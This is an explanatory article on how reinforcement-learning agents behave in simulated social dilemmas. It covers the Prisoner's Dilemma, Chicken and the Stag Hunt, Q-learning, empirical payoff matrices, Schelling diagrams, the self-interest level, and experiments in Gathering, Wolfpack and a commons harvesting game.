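# Studying cooperation with reinforcement-learning agents in simulated social dilemmas

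## What is a social dilemma, and what does a reinforcement-learning agent do in one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party can gain by not cooperating, even though all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. In overfishing, for example, each fisher profits from a bigger catch, but the fish stock collapses if everyone takes one. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for more than seventy years, using laboratory experiments with human volunteers and mathematical models of populations. Computer scientists have since begun to study them by putting software agents into a simulated world where selfish behaviour is rewarded and observing whether the agents learn to cooperate. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that bring reward become more frequent.

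### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. To cooperate is to act for the joint benefit at a cost or risk to oneself; to defect is to act for oneself at the other's expense. Four letters stand for what a player can earn: R if both cooperate, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone, and P if both defect. (They abbreviate reward, sucker, temptation and punishment.) Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a convenient set of values:

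| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

The payoffs in the table above arise when each player starts with 1 and can give it up so that the other player receives 3. If both give it up, each ends with 3. If neither does, each still has 1. If only one does, that player ends with 0 and the other with 4. Game theorists call the general version the donation game, in which a cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024, *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*). Here c is 1 and b is 3, and adding each player's starting 1 to the payoffs gives the table.

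Keeping the 1 is better whatever the other player does, because it earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone.

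Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, tested a game of this kind in early 1950. Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists, came up with the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing while the other stays silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game one hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, commented that behaviour over a hundred rounds does not settle what is rational in a single one. In a long series, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Learning agents nearly always play long series, so Nash's caution applies to them too.

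### Greed, fear and two neighbouring games

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a family. Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

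Without the third condition, mutual cooperation might not be the best joint plan. If T were 7 in the running example, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

The fourth condition holds the two reasons to defect. Greed is the case T > R, where exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating in return. Fear is the case P > S, where a player facing a defector does better to defect as well. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words purely for differences in payoff, with no claim about anyone's feelings, which is the only reading that makes sense for software. Leibo and colleagues' values for three standard games separate the two:

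| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result, so a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate and get 1. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, since 4 beats 3, but going after the stag alone brings nothing. In both games the better choice depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating is better in the Stag Hunt if that probability is above one half, and in Chicken if it is below one half.

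A player who is certain that the partner will cooperate does best to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this certainty makes no difference, because defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does. In Chicken it gives the player a reason to defect. Some writers have reserved the term "social dilemma" for games with a dominant strategy, which would leave only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fatima and colleagues report that much of the literature has since adopted a looser definition that includes all three games.

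### Larger groups

In a public goods game, many players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits all of them. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give a standard form. Each of n players puts an amount a between 0 and 1 into a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, and all players share the result equally. Player i earns

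$$\Pi_i = \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j - a_i .$$

Each unit returns r/n to the player who contributed it. When r is less than n, each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If r is also greater than 1, the group still does better when everyone contributes. With four players and r = 2, full contribution earns each player a net 1, while a free rider among three contributors earns 1.5. The running Prisoner's Dilemma example is a two-player public goods game in which each player can stake 4, the pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally, and 1 is added to each player's net result.

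A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery, that anyone may draw on and that overuse ruins. Garrett Hardin's 1968 article in *Science* made a shared pasture the standard example. Each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass. Defecting here means taking too much, and the temptation grows as others hold back, because they leave more to take. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes a simulated version, the commons game, in which agents harvest a shared resource and can also "tag" one another. Heavy harvesting and conflict can benefit an individual in the short run and lower the whole group's output later. A single payoff table cannot represent this game, because what an agent can earn at any point depends on what everyone took earlier.

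### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in a repeating loop. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and it usually outputs a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of stepping left. Training changes the policy so that actions with good consequences become more probable. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, trace this idea to Edward Thorndike's animal experiments at the end of the nineteenth century and the resulting "Law of Effect", according to which an animal tends to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and drop those followed by discomfort.

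The agent's target is the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. At γ = 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for less than a hundredth of a percent. Defection often brings an immediate reward but reduces later ones, so γ can determine what an agent learns in a social dilemma.

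Q-learning is a method for estimating how good each action is. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After every step it corrects that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

- r is the reward the agent has just received.
- s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there, going by the current estimates. The factor γ discounts it, because it lies one step ahead.
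- r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is therefore a fresh estimate of what the action was worth. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error.
- α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects at once.

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the running Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that answers defection with defection. In this example, the best action has an invented value of 10 when the partner is about to cooperate and 8 when the partner is about to defect. With γ = 0.9, defecting against a cooperating partner gives a fresh estimate of 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, and cooperating gives 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Cooperating has the higher estimate even though its immediate reward is lower. If the old estimate for defecting was 10 and α is 0.1, the update raises it to 10.12. If γ is 0.4 and the two state values stay the same, defecting has the higher fresh estimate, 7.2 compared with 7.

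An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never test the alternatives. Q-learners therefore explore, most simply by taking a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε from 1, where every action is random, to 0.1 during training. They also replaced the table of Q values with a neural network, because a world that an agent observes as an image has far too many states to list. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that agents have trouble telling a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment.

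Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the parameters of the policy network, π_θ(a|s) for the probability that it assigns to action a in state s, and J(θ) for the discounted reward that the agent can expect. The basic formula is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π_θ(a|s) makes action a more probable. The formula weights that direction by the action's value and averages over the states and actions that the agent meets, so better actions gain probability at the expense of worse ones. The policy picks actions at random according to its probabilities, so the agent does some exploration automatically. In a single round of the running example, raising the probability of cooperation from 0 to 1 lowers a player's expected payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so the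 gradient always points towards defection. Any learned cooperation must therefore come from something that the single round leaves out.

### Several learners in one world

Researchers usually model a world with several agents as a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions change a shared state over many steps. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function for each player and a discount factor. Each player often observes only part of the state. An ordinary payoff table is the special case with a single state.

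The actions in such a world need not include one called "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues' agents have eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam and standing still. An agent's cooperativeness shows only in how it behaves over many time steps, for instance in how often it fires at a rival, so "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma when cooperative and defecting policies, matched against each other, earn payoffs that meet the four conditions above.

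The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. When a single agent uses Q-learning in a finite world, its estimates provably converge on the optimal values under certain conditions on the learning rate. The proof assumes that the world's rules stay fixed, so the guarantee does not extend to independent learners, whose environment changes as the other agents' policies change. Such an environment is called non-stationary.

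The Stag Hunt illustrates the problem. If the partner cooperates 60% of the time, hunting the stag earns 2.4 on average and hunting the hare earns 2.2. If the partner, which is still learning, starts cooperating only 40% of the time, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8. Hunting the hare is now the better action even though the payoff table hasn't changed, and the agent's estimates are out of date because they reflect how the partner used to behave. When the agent adapts, it makes the partner's estimates out of date too.

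Du and colleagues list non-stationarity among the main obstacles to training agents together. Leibo and colleagues call it "a feature, not a bug" for work that aims to describe behaviour, because real individuals also learn among other learners. They treat independence as a kind of bounded rationality in which agents do not reason about how the others learn.

### Evolutionary game theory

Biologists already had a theory of how behaviour spreads among players who do no reasoning. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized in 1973, models a population whose members play games against one another, each with a fixed strategy. Strategies with higher payoffs get copied more. Copying can happen through inheritance or imitation, so the theory covers customs as well as genes.

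One of its central ideas is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which, once a whole population plays it, can hold out against a small number of newcomers playing anything else. Write π(x|y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. By Maynard Smith's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out, σ is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy μ meets one of two conditions:

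- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ): newcomers do worse against the residents than the residents do among themselves; or
- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ): newcomers do equally well against residents, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1. Cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 while they earn 3. Both pure strategies are stable in the Stag Hunt. Neither is stable in Chicken, where the stable strategy with the numbers above is to cooperate half the time.

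The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978, describes how a population moves:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \phi)$$

Here x_i is the share of the population that plays strategy i, f_i is the average payoff of that strategy, φ is the average payoff of the whole population, and the dot denotes a rate of change. A strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the population average and rarer if it earns less, at a rate proportional to both the difference in payoff and the strategy's current share. For the running example, with x as the share of cooperators, the equation reduces to ẋ = −x(1 − x). This is negative for every mixture of cooperators and defectors, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero if there are any defectors at the start. A population without defectors stays as it is, but only because the equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent.

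The equation's bleak result relies on the assumption that the population is unlimited and anyone is equally likely to meet anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and May in which players on a grid meet only their neighbours. In these simulations, cooperators and defectors can coexist under some payoffs.

Imitation also requires knowing how well others are doing, while a reinforcement learner needs only its own rewards. Zheng and colleagues think this difference matters for explaining human behavior. They cite experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, and suggest that reinforcement learning may help explain the rest. The two are less distinct mathematically, since some simple learning rules are closely related to the replicator equation.

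### Two reasons to train agents in social dilemmas

Some researchers use the agents as models of how cooperation arises among people or animals. Leibo and colleagues ask "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" Modellers in this tradition tend to start from self-interested agents and add as little as they can, because a simpler account of cooperation is better. For example, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which cooperation is stable among learners, and finds that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested individuals to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation.

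Others want to build a system of agents that cooperates, and the title *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* sums up their attitude. Du and colleagues warn that training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to serve the group well, and that some further mechanism is usually necessary. Designers must also choose how to measure the group's success, for example by the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of the worst-off agent, perhaps alongside a measure of inequality. If agents help others once they are given a bonus for doing so, a designer has a working system, but a modeller has assumed the motive that needed explaining.

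## How can one tell whether a game world contains a social dilemma?

In a simulated world, "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, so researchers can't read their payoffs directly from the rules of the game. Two agents that end up with few apples may be in a social dilemma, or they may just be bad at collecting apples. To tell which, researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperation and which as defection, then measure the rewards each kind gets against the other.

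Leibo and colleagues built this decision into their definition of a sequential social dilemma, which consists of a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting. The policies' long-run payoffs must meet the four conditions from at least one starting state. A game world is therefore a dilemma only relative to two sets of policies, and much of the trouble with the test comes from how people choose those sets.

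### From behaviour to a payoff table

Sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones requires a measure of behaviour. In Gathering, where two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, Leibo and colleagues counted beam shots and divided by the time both agents were in play. In Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt a prey, they counted the wolves present at each capture. These measures vary continuously, so the definition needs two thresholds. A policy is cooperative if its aggressiveness is below the first threshold and defecting if it is above the second. Policies in between are excluded from the test.

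The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train agents under conditions that should lead to different behaviour, such as plentiful and scarce apples.
2. Sort the resulting policies into the two sets.
3. Draw two policies and let them play an episode (one run from start to reset) of the game under test. Cover every pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
4. Enter each agent's total reward in the cell for that pairing.
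5. Repeat until the cell averages settle, then check the four conditions.

The finished table is an empirical payoff matrix. Its payoffs are estimated by playing trained policies against one another, and choosing a whole policy counts as a single move. The technique comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024), Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald trace this approach to work on auctions and markets around 2000. They warn that an empirical game can differ from the real one because the simulator may be inaccurate, the table covers only some of the possible strategies, and its payoffs are noisy.

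At step 2, Leibo and colleagues took a shortcut for Gathering by using policies trained with plentiful apples and brief removals as the cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as the defectors. This is reasonable, since the defectors did fire more. But the experimenter chooses the training conditions as freely as the thresholds, and more extreme defectors may well give a different payoff table.

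The calculation also doesn't test whether the labels fit. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, ran the same kind of analysis on agents divided in four separate ways: by whether they tagged others, by speed, by discount factor and by the size of their neural networks. All four divisions give usable payoffs, but only the first looks much like a choice between cooperating and defecting.

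### A worked example

In a hypothetical game world, two agents gather apples and can attack each other. If neither attacks, each averages 30 apples per episode. If only one attacks, it gets 40 and the other gets 5. If both attack, each gets 15. So R = 30, T = 40, S = 5 and P = 15.

| Condition | Values | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | 30 > 15 | yes |
| R > S | 30 > 5 | yes |
| 2R > T + S | 60 > 45 | yes |
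| Greed, T > R | 40 > 30 | yes |
| Fear, P > S | 15 > 5 | yes |

Because both greed and fear are present, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues found the same ordering in most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas. According to them, the fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

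These are the true averages, which an experimenter has to estimate. Suppose the number of apples an agent collects varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 12, and the experimenter plays four episodes per pairing. Each estimated average then has a standard error of 12/√4 = 6, and the estimated difference P − S has a standard error of about 8.5. The true difference, 10, is only 1.2 standard errors above zero. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate of P will fall below the estimate of S in about one experiment in eight.

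One such experiment might estimate P = 9 and S = 11. If its other two estimates are right, the first three conditions and greed still hold, but fear does not. The game then looks like Chicken, in which an agent facing an aggressor does best to stay peaceful. With 100 episodes per pairing, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.7 and this mistake becomes very unlikely. However, if all 100 episodes use the same two policies, the averages are precise only for those two. Training with another seed might have produced a less aggressive defector, so the experimenter also needs policies from several training runs.

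Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that if no estimated payoff is off by more than ε, then at any Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, no player could gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching strategies. In the mistaken table above, ε is 6. One of its equilibria has one peaceful agent and one attacker, and in the true game the peaceful agent could gain 10 by attacking too, which is within the bound of 12. The theorem limits what a player loses by trusting the table, but it doesn't guarantee that the table shows the right type of game. To guarantee that, the errors in P and S must each be less than half the gap between them, which is 5 apples here.

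### More than two players

A payoff table for N players with two choices each has 2^N cells. But if the players are interchangeable, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many of the others cooperate. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, therefore replaces the table with two curves. C(x) is what an agent earns by cooperating when x of the others cooperate, and D(x) is what it earns by defecting. Comparing the curves at the same x shows whether the agent earns more by cooperating or defecting.

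The four-player public goods game from the previous section, with r = 2 and each player contributing everything or nothing, gives these values:

| Other contributors, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Defecting yields 0.5 more at every x, yet C(3) is greater than D(0), so all four players do better if everyone contributes than if no one does. At least three players must contribute for each contributor to get more than 0, the payoff when everyone defects. This number is the minimum viable coalition size, and Du and colleagues note that dilemmas with a larger minimum generally take more coordination to resolve. The curves can also cross, as in *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021), which has a world modelled on the Stag Hunt where six players either paddle or flail. According to the paper, an agent that joins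 three paddlers and two flailers gets about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the diagram to extend the definition to N players. Written with C and D, their conditions are:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
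- D(x) > C(x) when few others cooperate (fear), or when many do (greed), or both.

For two players, these are the first, second and fourth of the original conditions. The definition has no counterpart to the third, 2R > T + S, so it includes worlds where the group does best with a few defectors. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) excludes such worlds with a stricter test, which requires the group's total reward to rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others are doing. The invented apple world passes, with totals of 30, 45 and 60 for zero, one and two cooperators.

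### One world, several dilemmas

Changing a world's settings can change the type of game. Leibo and colleagues found Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma in Wolfpack by varying the capture radius and the bonus for hunting together. This doesn't count against the test, because the settings alter the payoffs. It is more of a problem when researchers get different answers for what is nominally the same world.

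Two papers present Schelling diagrams for the standard worlds Harvest and Clean Up. In Harvest, apples regrow faster near other apples and never regrow in a patch that agents have stripped. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The first paper, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), presents a fast reimplementation of such worlds. The second, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), varies the maps and hidden rules and uses five copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, in place of agents trained in the game.

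| | Cooperators and defectors | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | trained on partly shared reward; trained on own reward | defecting always pays | dilemma; cleaning takes at least two agents |
| Guo, Shi and colleagues | trained on common reward; trained on own reward | fear only | greed; cleaning takes at least three |
| Guo, Fang and colleagues | instructed to care about the group; instructed to care about own score | fear and greed | greed only |

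In a fourth result for Harvest, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everyone defects, which suggests that the incentive to defect is greed rather than fear.

These results may all be correct, because the maps, group sizes and rules differ. But the difference between them matters for explaining what agents do in Harvest. Agents that can count on one another have no reason to defect if fear is the only motive, but they still have one if greed is present. Researchers who rely on either claim need a diagram for the exact version of the world they use.

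The incentives also shift during training as the agents get better at playing under the same rules. After 500 episodes of Perolat and colleagues' commons game, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had stopped tagging, a further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers.

### Are the tested policies good enough?

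A payoff table built from weak policies can show a dilemma that better policies would escape. Willis and colleagues found an example in Externality Mushrooms, a world with five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. This looks like a standard public goods problem, and agents trained directly on their own rewards ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little.

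However, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green now benefits later when others eat the new green ones, so over a whole episode green is the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents learned this when Willis and colleagues first trained them alone, then added the other players one at a time. In the resulting diagram, cooperating is generally better for the individual, and the group's total reward is highest with one defector, so the world fails their test for a social dilemma. The low scores came from a learning algorithm that had trouble linking an action to a reward many steps later. Guo, Shi and colleagues report fear in their version of the mushroom world, but their defectors learned from individual reward and may also have failed to learn the long-term benefit of eating green.

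A second problem is that agents adapt to the partners they trained with. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents several times with different seeds and then swapped partners between runs. Rewards fell by 34% to 72% in a game of laser tag, depending on the map, but by 0.3% in an apple-gathering game without tagging. An empirical payoff matrix, especially its S and T entries, depends on matches between agents that did not train together, so where coordination matters, some of the measured payoff may reflect the agents' unfamiliarity with each other.

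Lanctot and colleagues address this problem by adding policies to the table. They train a new policy to do as well as it can against a mixture of the existing ones, add it to the table, estimate the missing payoffs and repeat. This search might find a policy that a two-by-two table leaves out. In the invented apple world, one such policy could be to stay peaceful until attacked and then fight back. Two agents with this policy would earn 30 each, while an attacker that met one would earn little more than 15, so an agent would do better against this partner by staying peaceful.

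### How far apart are private and common interest?

The tests so far give a yes or a no. Willis and colleagues also measure how strong a dilemma is. They let every agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so that agent i receives

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j .$$

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. For n agents, it lies between 1/n, where everyone in effect receives the same team reward, and 1, where no sharing is necessary. A low value means a severe dilemma.

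In the invented apple world, each agent keeps a share s of its apples and gives the rest to its partner. If the partner is peaceful, an agent gets 30 by staying peaceful and 40s + 5(1 − s) by attacking. If the partner attacks, the agent gets 5s + 40(1 − s) by staying peaceful and 15 by attacking. In both cases the two payoffs are equal at s = 5/7, so cooperation is the better choice as long as each agent keeps less than about 71% of its apples.

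In a Markov game, researchers have to estimate s* by training agents. Willis and colleagues first trained agents on their own rewards, then lowered s in stages, continuing each time from the policies already learned. They estimated s* as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they observed. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so they place s* between those values. For Clean Up, they place it between 0.25 and 0.29. Another agent's apple is worth about 40% as much to an agent as its own at s = 0.29, and 50% as much at s = 0.25.

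Guo, Shi and colleagues ran a similar sweep with a different criterion. Their Clean Up agents also did best when another's reward counted half as much as their own, but in their open version of Harvest, total reward kept rising until all rewards counted equally. This may be partly because s* depends on the training as well as the game. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned to cooperate at values of s slightly above s*. Their estimate is therefore the amount of sharing that gets agents trained with one particular learning algorithm to give up selfish habits they have already formed.

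### Measuring how the group fares

Once researchers have a dilemma, they need to describe what happens in it, and the reward of a single agent is a poor guide. Agents can become steadily better at harvesting while everyone's harvest shrinks. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for a group of N agents over an episode of T steps, where R^i is agent i's total reward:

- Efficiency, or total return, is the sum of all agents' rewards divided by T.
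- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: $E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. If the agents strip the map by step 200, it cannot exceed 200.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, that is, not in a time-out after a rival has tagged them.

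No single one of these measures is enough. In the invented apple world, equality is 1 both when the two agents show restraint and when they both attack, and 0.61 when only one attacks. The total distinguishes the best outcome from the worst, since the agents collect 60 apples when both show restraint and 30 when both attack. The measures can also move in opposite directions. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, efficiency and sustainability recovered late in training while peace declined, because agents in a time-out cannot harvest.

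Other researchers use measures of cooperation specific to each game world. In Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues count the waste that agents clear from the river. Guo, Shi and colleagues count the apples left on the map in Harvest, which normally indicates restraint. They found that this count is misleading when agents become too altruistic. Some agents left apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases agents may pick none at all, so the cooperation score is high but the harvest is very poor.

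## What do agents with selfish rewards learn to do?

A payoff table shows what cooperation and defection would earn, but not which one an agent will learn. To find out, researchers reward each agent only for what it collects itself, train all the agents together and record how they behave. Independent learners defect in some game worlds but not in others, so the common summary that they defect is too broad. The exceptions give some idea of when selfish learning leads to cooperation.

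### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues used Gathering to test whether scarcity leads to conflict. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a fixed number of steps. Two hits from an agent's beam remove a rival for a fixed time. A hit brings no reward or penalty to either agent, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

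Each agent was a separate deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each of the eight actions. Its input was a colour image of the area around the agent, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed away.

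Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. Aiming at a rival wastes time if apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, but if they grow back slowly, the agent loses every apple the rival takes, and a longer removal gives it more time to pick alone. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

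The same learning algorithm with the same selfish reward produced peaceful agents in one version of Gathering and aggressive agents in another. But the peaceful agents sacrificed nothing by being peaceful. Gathering stops being a social dilemma when there are enough apples, so peace in that version is weak evidence that selfish agents can cooperate.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, when either of the two wolves touches the prey, any wolf within a set distance of it (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. The premise is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can defend it.

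More wolves were present at each capture when the radius or the bonus for hunting together was larger. The wolves learned two ways to hunt together. In some runs they met first and then went after the prey as a pair, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

The effect of the bonus is more convincing than the effect of the capture radius. Cooperation is measured as the number of wolves inside the radius, so a larger radius will raise that number even if the wolves move as before, whereas a larger bonus can raise it only by changing what the wolves do.

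### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues then kept the games fixed and changed the agents. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Both games often have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs alone give no reason to expect network size to have opposite effects on cooperation.

Leibo and colleagues explain that cooperation and defection differ in difficulty. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can mostly ignore its rival and walk to the nearest apple, whereas an aggressive one has to line up its beam with a moving target. In Wolfpack, cooperators have to keep track of another agent, while a lone wolf only needs to find the prey. A larger network makes the more complicated behaviour easier to learn. This explanation fits both results, although they infer the difficulty of each behaviour from what it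 involves and don't measure it separately.

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, defected more. This is surprising because in the theory of repeated games, patience generally favours cooperation, since defection brings an immediate gain and a later loss. In Gathering the loss comes first, because an attacker must spend time aiming before it has the apples to itself. Suppose an agent loses one apple now by attacking and gains two extra apples 30 steps later. At γ = 0.99 the two later apples are worth about 1.5 immediate ones, so the attack is worthwhile. At γ = 0.9 they are worth less than a tenth of an apple. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues offer this explanation only for Gathering, and it is less clear why patient wolves should hunt alone.

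A third change was to how much recent experience each agent stored for its deep Q-network to learn from. Agents that stored a million steps defected less in both games than agents that stored 100,000. According to Leibo and colleagues, extra experience of a rival helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and extra experience gives wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

### Overharvesting and recovery in the commons game

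Gathering has only two agents and no resource that a group can ruin, because its apples always grow back. Perolat and colleagues added such a resource in their commons game. As in Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can again fire a beam, and here a single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

An agent that trained alone learned to harvest sustainably and followed a nearly optimal route around the map. This shows that agents using the learning algorithm can learn restraint when one agent bears all the consequences of overharvesting.

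A group of agents went through three phases:

- **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. The agents started out moving at random and picked apples they happened to run into. They learned to head for dense patches and, seeing no benefit from the beam, to stop using it. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever be.
- **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents had become so good at harvesting that apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
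- **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500 on. The agents discovered that when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for oneself. They began to fire in times of scarcity and later also when apples were more abundant. The harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

The recovery happened because agents temporarily removed each other with the beam, not because they learned to hold back. An agent that rivals hit ten times in an episode misses 250 of its 1,000 steps, and if this happened to all of twelve agents, only nine on average would be harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode. Once the beam was in regular use, an agent got more reward by firing than by not firing, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group would have done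 best with seven agents that never fired.

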